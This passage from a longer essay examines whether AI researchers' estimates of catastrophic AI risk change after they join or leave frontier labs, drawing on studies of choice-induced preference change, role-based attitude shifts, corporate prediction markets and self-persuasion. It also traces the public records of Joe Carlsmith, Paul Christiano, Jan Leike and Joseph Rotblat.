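If AI researchers resemble the nurses, a risk estimate recorded the week before an offer may come months too late. It may also be the wrong belief to record. The job seekers in these studies changed their opinions of what employers offered and of how much it mattered. For a researcher worried about AI, the closest equivalents are r, the share of the risk she would remove by working somewhere, and h, the risk her work would add. Her estimate of the risk could stay at 20% while, in the course of deciding, she came to think that a lab's safety team achieves more, and that the lab speeds up AI less, than she had believed. Comparing only her risk estimates would miss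 those changes.

### How noisy answers imitate drift

An investigator can also find drift where nobody has changed their mind, because people's answers vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose 100 researchers all put the risk at 30% in a survey. Half of them really hold 20% and answered too high, and the other half hold 40% and answered too low. Everyone who holds 20% joins a lab, and everyone who holds 40% goes elsewhere. When the investigator asks again, they all report their true views. The recruits' estimates seem to have fallen from 30% to 20%, and the others' to have risen from 30% to 40%. The 20-point gap between the groups is due entirely to sorting, but it looks like drift because the first survey showed no gap.

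Imperfect sorting can also produce this pattern. If the lab hires 80% of the people whose true estimate is 20% and 20% of those whose true estimate is 40%, the true average is 24% among recruits and 36% elsewhere. The investigator would still see estimates fall by six points at the lab and rise by six points outside it.

The error comes from selecting people by their first answer. A careful investigator may do this because it seems fair to compare lab recruits with people who gave the same estimate beforehand. Suppose she adds the researchers she left out, another 50 who believe the risk is 20% but said 10%, and another 50 who believe it is 40% but said 50%. If everyone who believes 20% again joins the lab, the recruits' first answers average 20% and the others' average 40%. Neither group's average changes between surveys, and the gap is already present in the first survey, before anyone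 changed jobs.

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out this problem in experiments on dissonance. Since Jack Brehm's work in 1956, psychologists had asked people to rate or rank a set of objects, choose between two of them, often a closely matched pair, and then rate or rank the whole set again. The chosen object tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. Psychologists called this spreading and took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen argued that spreading would appear even if preferences never changed, as long as rankings reflect preferences imperfectly and choices reflect them at least partly.

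Chen and Risen's proof resembles the example of the 100 researchers. Suppose people first rate object A d points above object B. If their preferences are stable, A's average lead in the second rating will again be d. But people who choose A tend to like it more, relative to B, than people who choose B do. So in the second rating, A's lead averages more than d among those who chose A and less than d among those who chose B. In both groups, the chosen object's average rating has risen relative to the rejected one's, although nobody's preferences have changed.

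Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated but holds in a particular case. The example of the 100 researchers specifies what everyone believes, so it doesn't depend on the theorem. Chen and Risen also had experimental evidence.

In the first experiment, 80 students at the University of Chicago ranked 15 art prints. Half of them then chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, and ranked all 15 again. The other half ranked the prints a second time before making that choice, and did not know it was coming. The spread, which is the chosen print's rise plus the rejected print's fall, averaged 2.20 ranks in the group that chose before the second ranking and 1.75 in the group that chose after it. The choice could not have caused the spread in the second group, because those students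 had not yet made it when they ranked the prints. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, 100 students expected to receive the print they chose, which gave them more to justify. The spread was 1.94 ranks for those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose at the end. This time the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

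The same design would work for AI researchers. An investigator could record their risk estimates twice before any of them has a job decision to make, then wait to see who joins a lab. Suppose that among people who first said 30%, the average for those who later join a lab falls by four points between the two surveys, relative to everyone else's. Job offers couldn't have caused that fall, because both surveys came before them. If a later study finds a relative fall of six points among people who accepted a lab's offer between its two surveys, only about two of those points are evidence that taking the job changed their estimates.

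To find out when the error is largest, Izuma and Murayama simulated people whose true preferences never changed (*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, 2013). The error grew with noise in the first rating and shrank with noise in the second rating or the choice. For AI researchers, the error would be largest in a comparison of an offhand number from an old podcast with a careful estimate from a later essay.

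Izuma and Murayama list Vroom's and Lawler's job studies among those most vulnerable to the criticism. The experiments by Simon and colleagues are less vulnerable because they grouped students by their choice without first selecting those whose ratings were close. But a passing mood could have affected both a student's choice and the ratings made minutes later. In the second experiment, some students may have come to like Bonnie's Best more for no particular reason while they waited, and so chosen it.

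### How much choosing changes attitudes

Several designs avoid the problem Chen and Risen identified. In one, which Izuma and Murayama describe, Tali Sharot and colleagues led people to believe they were choosing between holiday destinations shown on a screen for two thousandths of a second. The screen had shown only meaningless strings of letters, so the choices could not reveal a preference. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they thought they had picked.

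Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that had dealt with the criticism and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis based on the traditional method. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They found an effect of 0.40 and no evidence that selective publication explained it. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences, but by about two thirds as much as the earlier meta-analysis suggested. These results don't convert into percentage points of risk, and a preference for a poster or a holiday is a different kind of attitude from a belief about how likely a catastrophe is.

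Another kind of dissonance experiment is closer to what applicants do when they explain why they want to work somewhere. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The students, on average, strongly opposed higher tuition fees. Two groups wrote arguments for raising them. The experimenters reminded one group that they were free to refuse and simply told the other to begin. A third group wrote about other issues the university might consider.

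Students reminded that they were free to refuse changed their attitudes about as much as students who got no reminder. Support for higher fees rose by 1.00 points in the first group and 0.97 in the second, compared with 0.47 among students who wrote about something else. Dissonance theory predicts a larger change among students who feel free to refuse, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

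Critics objected that students without the reminder might also have experienced dissonance, because they still felt fairly free to decline, rating their freedom at 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 9. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues replied in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that nine earlier studies had reported even higher ratings in the equivalent group, and that researchers had still interpreted those studies as support for the theory. Sleegers and colleagues agreed that their own result does not disprove dissonance theory, since it tests only one of several methods. But the published evidence for that method is weak, because most of the earlier studies had small samples, including the experiment they set out to replicate, which had only ten students in each group.

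For job applicants, the more relevant finding is that writing arguments for a position moved people toward it, whether or not the experimenters stressed that they were free to refuse. Someone who spends weeks preparing to tell a lab's interviewers why its approach is right may persuade themselves, and so may an applicant to a nonprofit that campaigns against the labs. The experiment does not show whether the students changed their views to justify what they had written or because they had thought of some good arguments.

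### Joe Carlsmith's record

Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic is unusually well documented in public records. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, he multiplied the probabilities of six premises to get about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen above 10%.

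His estimate therefore at least doubled in about a year while he stayed with the same employer. If he had moved to a new organisation in 2021, an observer might easily have attributed the rise to his new colleagues. He had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since the beginning of 2019, on a team that investigated the organisation's main beliefs about AI. His early figures came before Anthropic could have influenced him as an employer, but Open Philanthropy could already have done so.

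Carlsmith published his explanation of the move on 3 November 2025, when he had just left Open Philanthropy and had accepted the job at Anthropic but not yet started. He put the risk in double digits and wrote that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the median person at Anthropic, among both the leadership and the staff. He thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find, and this had made him more pessimistic.

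If accepting the job had made him want to believe that AI was safe, his statement would probably have been more reassuring. But he may still have become less worried, since "above 10%" and "double-digit" would both be true of someone whose estimate fell from 40% to 15%. The 2022 figure also covered one kind of catastrophe by 2070, while the 2025 statement gave no date and referred more broadly to the technology destroying humanity's future. The records make it unlikely that his estimate fell to a few percent, but they don't rule out smaller changes.

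They are less informative about his opinion of Anthropic, which was more likely to shift while he was deciding. He viewed the company tentatively favourably, partly because he thought leading AI companies were unusually well placed to do some useful things, but he was less sure of this view than he would have liked. He also knew people who worked on safety at Anthropic and thought their work worthwhile. To find out whether his opinion had improved as the job became a real possibility, an investigator would need a statement of it from before he considered going.

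Carlsmith expected some of these problems. He thought an AI company could be an echo chamber that distorts its employees' views, and felt lucky to have published many of his own before joining. He planned to stay in touch with people who see AI differently. But he declined to promise that his worldview would not move closer to that of his new colleagues, since he might learn something that justified the change. He also acknowledged that owning shares in the company could bias him, and readers later debated this.

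He said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from doing the kind of public writing he wanted to do. He also hoped that if he concluded that working at Anthropic was a mistake, he would admit it and leave. He thought he was more likely, though, to leave because he could do better work elsewhere. Outsiders can check his later conduct against these statements, but none of them includes a risk estimate at which he would resign.

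In a March 2026 talk at Yale Law School, Joe Carlsmith said that he had helped write the constitution for Claude, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI to behave. He was speaking for himself and not for the company, but the talk confirms that he took up the work he had planned. The most useful addition to the record would be an update of his 2021 calculation with the same six premises and the same deadline. It would show whether his overall estimate had changed since he joined, and whether the change came from a particular view, such as how hard alignment is or how soon powerful systems will arrive.

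Carlsmith joined Anthropic more than three years after publishing a risk estimate above 10%, and he arrived more worried than most of his new colleagues. His case clearly shows that people don't have to think the risk is small before they will join a frontier lab. If Anthropic's average estimate is lower than Open Philanthropy's, his arrival narrowed the difference.

Carlsmith's case does not support generalisations about other recruits. He had written publicly about AI risk for years and published a long account of his doubts when he changed jobs, which few people do. Someone whose estimate fell from 30% to 10% during a series of interviews might never mention it. We also cannot observe what Carlsmith would have believed by November 2025 if he had turned Anthropic down.

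## Estimates after a move to a different workplace

Carlsmith's published record stops just before his first day at Anthropic. Much of the influence that critics of the labs worry about would come over the following months and years among new colleagues. An investigator can look for it by following people who change workplaces and seeing whether their risk estimates change too.

### What a move should do to an estimate

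If sorting explains the gap between two workplaces, people take their estimates with them. A researcher who leaves an organisation outside the labs with an estimate of 40% will still say 40% after three years at a lab, unless news about AI has changed her mind. If drift explains the gap, her estimate should approach the average of her new colleagues. A simple model is that she closes a fixed share, k, of the remaining distance each year. If E is her estimate on arrival and W is the workplace's average, then:

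estimate after t years = W + (E − W) × (1 − k)^t

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lab averages 15% and k is 0.2. Her estimate falls from 40% to 35% after one year, 31% after two and 28% after three. If she then returns to an organisation that averages 40%, the same process raises her estimate to about 34% over the next three years. If it stayed at 28% instead, she might have learned something at the lab that she still found convincing elsewhere, or she might just have got used to thinking that way.

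If researchers fit their estimates to the employer, those who move the other way, from the lab to the outside organisation, should become more worried at a similar rate. News can raise or lower everyone's estimates, but it is unlikely to make one group of movers calmer and the other more worried over the same months.

Slow drift is hard to detect in the first year. Suppose that temporary fluctuations give the difference between a person's answers a year apart a standard deviation of 15 points, and that drift totals 5 points in that year. An investigator then needs (2.8 × 15 / 5)², or about 71 movers, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drift at the usual significance level. If she also has to subtract the effect of news by comparing movers with people who stayed, she needs about 141 people in each group. After three years the drift has reached about 12 points, and about 24 people in each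 group are enough. A longer follow-up is therefore more useful than a larger sample, which would be hard to recruit because few researchers move between workplaces where views on risk are very different.

### Attitudes that change with the role

*The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants* (1956), by Seymour Lieberman, is the classic study of this kind. In 1951 Lieberman surveyed nearly all the factory workers at a home appliance company in the American Midwest. By the end of 1952, 23 of them had become foremen and 35 had become union stewards, who represent workers in disputes with management. He surveyed both groups again, along with workers who had resembled them in the first survey but had stayed in their old jobs.

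The new foremen had become more favourable to management than the workers whose roles had not changed. The new stewards had become more favourable to the union, though the change was smaller. Lieberman had everyone's answers from before the promotions, so he could tell that the foremen had not simply been the company's strongest supporters from the start.

A recession then let him study what happens when people return to their old jobs. By 1954, eight of the foremen had returned to the shop floor and twelve were still foremen. Among the twelve, the share who called the company a good place to work rose from 33% in 1951 to 92% in 1952 and 100% in 1954. Among the eight, two had said so as workers, six said so as foremen, and four said so after returning. Opposition among the eight to giving the union more say in setting work standards returned fully to its original level. One had opposed this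 as a worker, five opposed it as foremen, and one opposed it after returning.

This is close to what drift predicts, and it is more convincing because the recession, not a dislike of management, sent the men back. But there were only eight of them, and the stewards who returned to ordinary work showed no such clear reversal.

Lieberman thought becoming a steward changed people less than becoming a foreman because it changed less of their lives. A foreman gave up his old work and his union membership, whereas a steward kept working alongside the same people. An AI researcher who moves from a nonprofit to a lab is somewhere between the two. She has a new employer, a new salary and perhaps shares in the company, but she may do similar research, read the same forums and keep most of her friends. The foreman's attitudes also concern his own workplace, where he learns daily what management is like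 and has new interests to defend when someone asks about the union. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a question about the wider world, and a lab employee can go on thinking the danger is high while liking the company more each year.

### Conduct can change without a change of mind

*Hosting Media Bias* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2022), a much larger study, followed French radio and television hosts between 2002 and 2020. It covered 6.3 million shows and identified the political leaning, if any, of 309,416 guests. Many hosts had worked for more than one outlet, so the researchers could separate the host's influence from the employer's. If the share of airtime a host gives to left-wing guests changes when she moves to another outlet, the outlet is probably responsible, but if it stays the same wherever she works, the choice is probably hers.

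The latest version, *Political Bias in the Media* (2025), attributes three quarters of the differences in political coverage to decisions made by the outlet. If two channels differed by 20 points in the airtime they gave to the right, one would expect about 15 of those points to come from the channels' decisions. Journalists' own preferences played a minor role.

The study also covers journalists whose workplace changed owners. In 2015 the businessman Vincent Bolloré took over the Canal+ group, which includes the news channel CNews. Radical-right guests had 7.4% of the channel's airtime in 2013–14, and their share had risen by nearly 15 percentage points by 2019–20. Many journalists left after the takeover, but those who stayed mostly adapted to the new editorial line. Using salary data, Cagé and colleagues found that this compliance cost the new owner almost nothing.

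The takeover is a useful model for AI workplaces, but applying its measurements to them would be misleading. An owner can tell a host whom to invite, and the host can comply without changing her politics, but a manager cannot order an employee to believe that the risk is 10%. The French results are therefore better evidence about what lab staff might say in public, or agree to work on, than about the estimates they hold. The researchers also attribute how readily journalists complied to their weak bargaining position in a declining industry. Experienced AI researchers have a strong bargaining position because several rich companies compete to hire them, so they have less reason to go along with a line they dislike.

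### Optimism inside companies

Company forecasts come closer to risk estimates, because employees give probabilities and can win prizes for being right. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets where staff at Google, Ford and Koch Industries bet on future events. At Google, any employee could trade on questions such as whether a product would launch on time or how many users Gmail would have by the end of the quarter. They traded in artificial currency, which Google converted into raffle tickets for prizes. A contract that pays 1 if a deadline is met and trades at 0.70 implies a 70% chance of meeting it, so researchers can compare prices with how often each kind of event happened.

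Google's prediction markets overpriced outcomes that were good for the company, mainly on questions about whether projects would finish on schedule. On questions about outside news, the traders underpriced them. Koch's markets, which covered outside events such as commodity prices, showed almost no bias towards good outcomes for the firm. Google employees traded more optimistically than others when they or their friends worked on the project in question.

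Cowgill and Zitzewitz considered that employees may join a company partly because they are optimistic about its future, and that belonging to it may make them more optimistic. If belonging were the main cause, optimism should grow with length of service. But newly hired employees traded most optimistically, while longer-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more money on their trades. The market's overall bias had also essentially disappeared by the end of the period.

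This pattern fits people who arrive too hopeful and then learn. Most of Google's new recruits had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they didn't yet know that official deadlines were closer to goals than to forecasts. However, comparing new and longer-serving employees at one time is weaker evidence than following each person, because the optimists may have left the company, or people hired earlier may have been more cautious from the start. Traders who lost money were also less likely to keep trading, which would make the market more accurate even if no one had learned anything.

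The greatest difference from AI risk is that Google's questions had answers within months, so someone who bet on the wrong launch date could see the mistake. An employee who puts the chance of human extinction at 2% instead of 20% gets no such correction, so there is little reason to expect the bias to fade with experience in the same way. The evidence also suggests that lab employees may be more over-optimistic about their own team's success than about AI in general. In the earlier formula, they would overestimate r, the share of the risk their work removes, while p would stay the same.

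When Google's share price rose by 2%, prices for good outcomes in its internal prediction markets were about 3 to 4 points higher around that day, but the effect soon vanished. An investigator who surveys movers in a good week and stayers in a bad one could therefore mistake a passing mood for a change caused by the move. In an earlier paper, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found strong correlations between the trades of people who sat within a few feet of each other. Neighbours may work on the same things and hear the same news, but the result is another reason to compare a mover with her own team as well as with the whole company.

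### When chance picks the side

In all of these studies, people had some say in where they worked or how long they stayed. An experiment can remove sorting by assigning people to sides at random. Any difference between the sides beyond what chance would produce must then be an effect of being on one side or the other.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, did this at four international debating competitions, where the rules assign each team at random to argue for or against a motion. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued over 19 motions, such as whether to regret the EU's freedom of movement. After learning their side, they had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements, each of which would help one side's case if true, were correct, with a cash prize for accuracy.

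Before the debaters knew which side they would argue, the two sides gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for the motion rated facts that supported it about 7 points more probable than their opponents did. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, which measured how strong they thought the case was. The gap on this question was about 6 points. Compared with the adjudicators, who had no side to argue, both sides seem to have moved by similar amounts.

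Hearing the other side for an hour didn't close the gaps. Afterwards they were about 5 points on the facts and 8 on the strength of the case, although debaters could now list more arguments for their opponents. The next day, the factual gap was still 80% as large as it had been just after the debate. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a factual gap about half as large as the others', but they were no less biased about the strength of their case.

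That last measure is probably closer to a risk estimate, which depends on weighing many arguments and can't be looked up. If so, expertise may protect AI researchers from persuading themselves less than one would hope. The effect also varied widely between motions and was only weakly visible when debaters divided money between charities, so the 7 points can't be taken as how far people persuade themselves in general.

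Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had found larger effects in bargaining experiments in the 1990s. In one, 160 people played the plaintiff or defendant in an invented lawsuit. Schwardmann and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that the plaintiffs predicted a judge would award about $14,500 more than the defendants predicted, and put a fair settlement about $17,700 higher.

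In a later experiment, 94 people learned which side they were on either before or after reading the case materials. Learning it beforehand widened the disagreement about the judge's decision by 0.93 standard deviations and about a fair settlement by 1.09. An exact replication in 2019 found effects of 0.39 and 0.65, still sizeable but about half as large on average.

If the process behind the timing result also operates at AI companies, employees who first meet the arguments about AI risk in company training sessions should move their estimates further towards the employer's than employees who studied those arguments for years before taking the job. The first group resembles the participants who had a side before they read the case, and the second resembles those who read the case first. A survey could test this prediction.

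The effect could be much larger for salaried researchers than for debaters, who argue for an hour and may defend the opposite view the same afternoon. A researcher can spend years on one side, with a career and perhaps a fortune depending on it. But nobody orders most researchers to argue that AI is safe, and many are free to disagree with their employer or say they don't know. The experiments show that a role can change what people believe within minutes, without any sorting, but they can't be used to work out a value for k.

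*Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority* describes a pair of field experiments in real workplaces. For six weeks, some groups of workers had a 20-minute weekly meeting in which they talked and their supervisors listened. Up to a month after the meetings ended, these workers were less deferential to authority in general, and believed less that the world is just, than workers who had not taken part. The differences were roughly one standard deviation. Nothing about society at large had changed, so a small change in daily routine apparently altered how people saw the world beyond the factory. These experiments are closer to ordinary employment than a debate is, though they measured attitudes to authority rather than estimates of the probability of extinction.

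### Paul Christiano's record

Paul Christiano's career is one of the best chances to see what happens when an AI researcher leaves a lab and later returns. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on AI safety for the US government. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company's safety practices.

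He has estimated the risk at each stage, though never in quite the same terms:

| Date | Position | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | Failure to align AI lowers the expected value of the long-term future by about 10% |
| April 2023 | Alignment Research Center | 22% chance of an AI takeover, and 46% that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| September 2026 | Joining OpenAI's board | A "meaningful risk" of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near term |
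| November 2026 | OpenAI's board | About 10% chance of an AI takeover in the next year |

The 2019 figure comes from an interview with AI Impacts, and the 2023 figures come from a post called *My views on "doom"*. They measure different things, so they don't show that Christiano's estimate more than doubled after he left the lab. The 46% covers many ways of ruining the future besides misaligned AI, and a 22% chance of a takeover could reduce the future's expected value by less than 22%, because some takeovers might leave something worth having. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out between the two statements and alarmed many people who had not changed jobs. In the 2023 post, Christiano warned that he might say 50% on one day and 33% or 66% on others, which is too much variation for two numbers to establish a trend.

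His return to OpenAI is more informative. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September, he wrote that he "now" believed the risk was near, because AI capabilities had recently advanced so fast and alignment was still so hard. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he was joining because he thought OpenAI could lower it significantly if it responded well. By his own account, the change of view came before the move and was part of the reason for it. An investigator whose first record of his views dated from November could not tell whether joining the board had caused his alarm.

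His statements since joining do not seem to have become more reassuring. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI labs to stop working on better algorithms immediately. In a lecture the same month, he gave a broader estimate, a chance of perhaps 20% that within a year misaligned AI will prevent people from living normally because they are dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage. He added that a race to build AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover roughly a coin flip, according to *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026).

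The clearest change is in how soon Christiano expects dangerous systems. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 15% chance that AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy, would exist by 2030. In a second interview in November 2026 (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slows down. Overthrowing a government presumably requires less capable AI than building a Dyson sphere, but the difference in dates is large. Public progress in AI over those three years would explain the difference even if his move to a new workplace had no effect.

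Christiano's case therefore fits neither pattern well. Simple sorting predicts that his estimate would stay stable, and drift predicts that it would fall after he rejoined a company whose staff averaged about 21% in Bensinger's small survey. But he had been on the board for only about two months, and his role is limited. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's own board, and Patel still describes him as head of the Alignment Research Center. With k at 0.2 and a distance of 20 points, even two months of full-time exposure would move an estimate by less than one point.

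Some of his peers expect the affiliation to affect what he says. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave in "low-integrity ways". The accusation concerns candour more than belief, and what researchers say can differ from what they believe.

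### Jan Leike and others who changed labs

Jan Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI in early 2021 and later co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, wrote that OpenAI had come to prioritize products over safety, and joined Anthropic the same month.

He left because he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and his team had struggled to get enough computing power. In terms of the earlier formula, his r at OpenAI had fallen, which is a good reason to leave at any value of p. He had not said that he had become more pessimistic about AI, though some observers took his resignation as a sign of this.

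Leike's opinions about alignment sound similar before and after the move. In December 2022, at OpenAI, he published *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. In January 2026, at Anthropic, he published *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*. Coxon, who made the same move before resigning over the risk, says Anthropic's staff take the danger more seriously than OpenAI's. If that is right, drifting toward his new colleagues' views should have made Leike more worried, but he became, if anything, more hopeful. That may reflect what he saw at Anthropic, the satisfaction of working somewhere he approved of, or the temperament he brought with him.

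Numerical estimates would make it easier to tell whether a researcher's view changed after a move, but the best-known one is too wide to help. In 2023, while at OpenAI, Jan Leike put his p(doom) at 10–90%. If he gave the same range today, after moving to Anthropic, his central estimate could still have risen from 20% to 80% or fallen from 80% to 20%.

Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, published an essay called *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025. He and Leike both had leading roles in alignment research at Anthropic and wrote within about two months of each other. Their titles don't contradict each other, but each man's emphasis resembles that of the place he came from. This would be expected if people keep much of their outlook when they move. However, this is only one pair, and Hubinger's views may have softened a good deal since his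 time at MIRI. The estimate of more than 10% that Axios reported would fit someone who had always said 15% as well as someone who had come down from 80%.

### Why movers mislead

Like Carlsmith, these few people are prominent and had reputations as independent thinkers before they moved. A junior engineer who depends on her manager for promotion is probably easier to influence, and she leaves no public record of her estimates. The known cases may therefore understate how much ordinary staff members' estimates drift after they join a lab.

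People also choose where to move. Someone with a 40% risk estimate who finds a lab's outlook unbearable won't go there, so the movers are those who expected to get along with their new colleagues. Most well-documented moves are also between similar places. If the average estimates at two labs differ by 5 points, a mover who closes a fifth of the gap each year shifts by one point in the first year, which is too small to distinguish from a change of mood. A move between MIRI and a frontier lab would be a much better test, but such moves are rare.

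The most serious problem, which Christiano's statement illustrates, is that people may move because their view has already changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher's estimate falls from 40% to 30% over two years at a nonprofit, then to 20% over two years at a lab. An estimate recorded when she moved would show that half of the fall came before she joined the lab. The other half may just be the same trend continuing.

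Self-selection is less of a problem when a workplace changes around its staff. The hosts at Canal+ had not chosen Bolloré when he bought it. Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind in April 2023, which gave many researchers new managers and colleagues though they had not applied for new jobs. If someone had recorded both groups' risk estimates in 2022, a second survey could have shown whether the estimates converged after the merger, and how much more they converged than those of researchers elsewhere. Companies reorganise often enough that an investigator could run the first survey before the next merger.

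## Who leaves, when they leave and where they go

A merger can change an employee's workplace without her changing jobs. Her reason for working there can also stop being true, for instance because the company drops a policy she relied on. If her theory of change keeps her in the job, she should leave when its central premise fails, and go somewhere that fits her new view. If she came up with the theory afterwards to justify a job she wanted anyway, she will probably stay and find another reason.

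### The failed-premise test

To use this as a test, an investigator needs a dated record of why the person took or kept the job, made when the premise behind that decision still looked sound. The premise must also be one that events could show to be false. "I work here because the company will stop if its models become dangerous" can turn out to be false in a way outsiders can see, but no event would contradict "I hope to make AI go well."

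She then establishes when the premise failed and when the employee found out, which may be months before the public did.

The hardest step is working out what the employee should do, given her other beliefs. In the earlier formula, a job is worth p × r − h, where p is the risk estimate, r the share of the risk that the work removes, and h the risk it adds. For the invented researcher with p = 0.5, a lab job with r = 5 and h = 1 is worth 1.5, and outside work is worth 1.0. Suppose she thinks h is only 1 because the lab has promised to pause if its models become too dangerous, and the lab then withdraws the promise. If h rises to 2, the lab job is worth 0.5 and she should leave. If h rises only to 1.3, the job is still worth 1.2 and she should stay, even though she cared about the promise.

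An employee can have honest reasons to stay. Most people have several reasons for a job, and losing one need not change the decision. A safety researcher at a company that employs few of them may also be hard to replace, which keeps her r high even if she thinks worse of the company. But in this example, staying is justified for any h up to 1.5, and an employee who picks the value after the promise has gone can easily pick one that justifies staying. So the investigator needs to know beforehand how much each premise mattered to the employee.

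If the employee stays, the investigator looks at the reason she now gives. Her account is supported if that reason appears in the old record and was strong enough to justify the job by itself. A reason she first mentions after an earlier premise has failed fits rationalization, although people sometimes discover good reasons late. It would be much stronger evidence of rationalization if she replaced one failed premise after another over a long period and never changed jobs. She may also respond without resigning, by moving from work that makes models more capable to safety work, or by pressing the company to restore what it dropped.

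When a researcher leaves, her destination helps to show which belief changed. Doing the same work at a rival is consistent with having stopped trusting one company, but not with thinking that nobody can build the technology safely. Leaving doesn't prove good faith, because someone who resigns after a quarrel or a missed promotion can give a principled reason afterwards, just as someone who stays can.

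### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat is a good historical example because he said his work on the atomic bomb rested on one premise, and he left when it failed. He realised in early 1939 that such a bomb might be possible, and spent months deciding whether he could justify working on one. He concluded that a bomb would deter Hitler from using his own, and acted on this after Germany overran Poland that September. In January 1944 he arrived at the Los Alamos laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb.

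His premise weakened over the following months. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he recalled seeing how much labour and money the Americans needed, and concluding that Germany was unlikely to build a bomb during the war. In March General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at dinner that the bomb would serve to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Underwood (2009), *Joseph Rotblat*, quotes Rotblat as saying that he carried on because the Germans might still find a shortcut. In October James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, told him that intelligence showed Germany was not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

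In the formula, p was the chance of a German bomb. Once p was close to zero, p × r was too, however useful his work might have been, which left only the harm. Few AI researchers are likely to see a premise fail so completely.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat lists the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and those scientists thought debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others argued that a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples and left it to others to decide how to use their work.

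The argument about Japan was a separate reason to work on the bomb, so a scientist who had believed it all along could consistently stay. Curiosity and career worries were unrelated to a German bomb. Scientists who stayed for those reasons either had never relied on the German threat to justify their work or had replaced it with another reason, and Rotblat's list doesn't show which.

Chadwick had also given him information that his colleagues at Los Alamos lacked. Martin Sherwin, the historian who interviewed him, was surprised that anyone there had it by October, because an Allied mission found direct evidence only in December and the news took much longer to reach the laboratory. A physicist who was still working on the bomb in January 1945 out of fear of Germany may therefore have been consistent, but that fear could not explain continuing after Germany surrendered in May.

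Rotblat's later career fits his account. He had concluded that even pure research soon has applications, and he wanted to choose how his own work was used, so he moved into medical physics. He also campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life.

An investigator who relied on the official reason for Rotblat's departure in 1944 would have got the case wrong. That reason was worry about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland, but the museum describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. Intelligence officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. He showed that the accusations were false, but the intelligence chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving.

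He gave his own version more than 40 years later, and some details vary. His written account has Groves saying that the bomb's "real purpose" was to subdue the Soviets, but in the interview this was only "one purpose". He did not claim that his reasoning was better than his colleagues'. He told Sherwin that somebody in any large group will be at one end of the spectrum, and that he felt unusually responsible because he had started the British work on the bomb.

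### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

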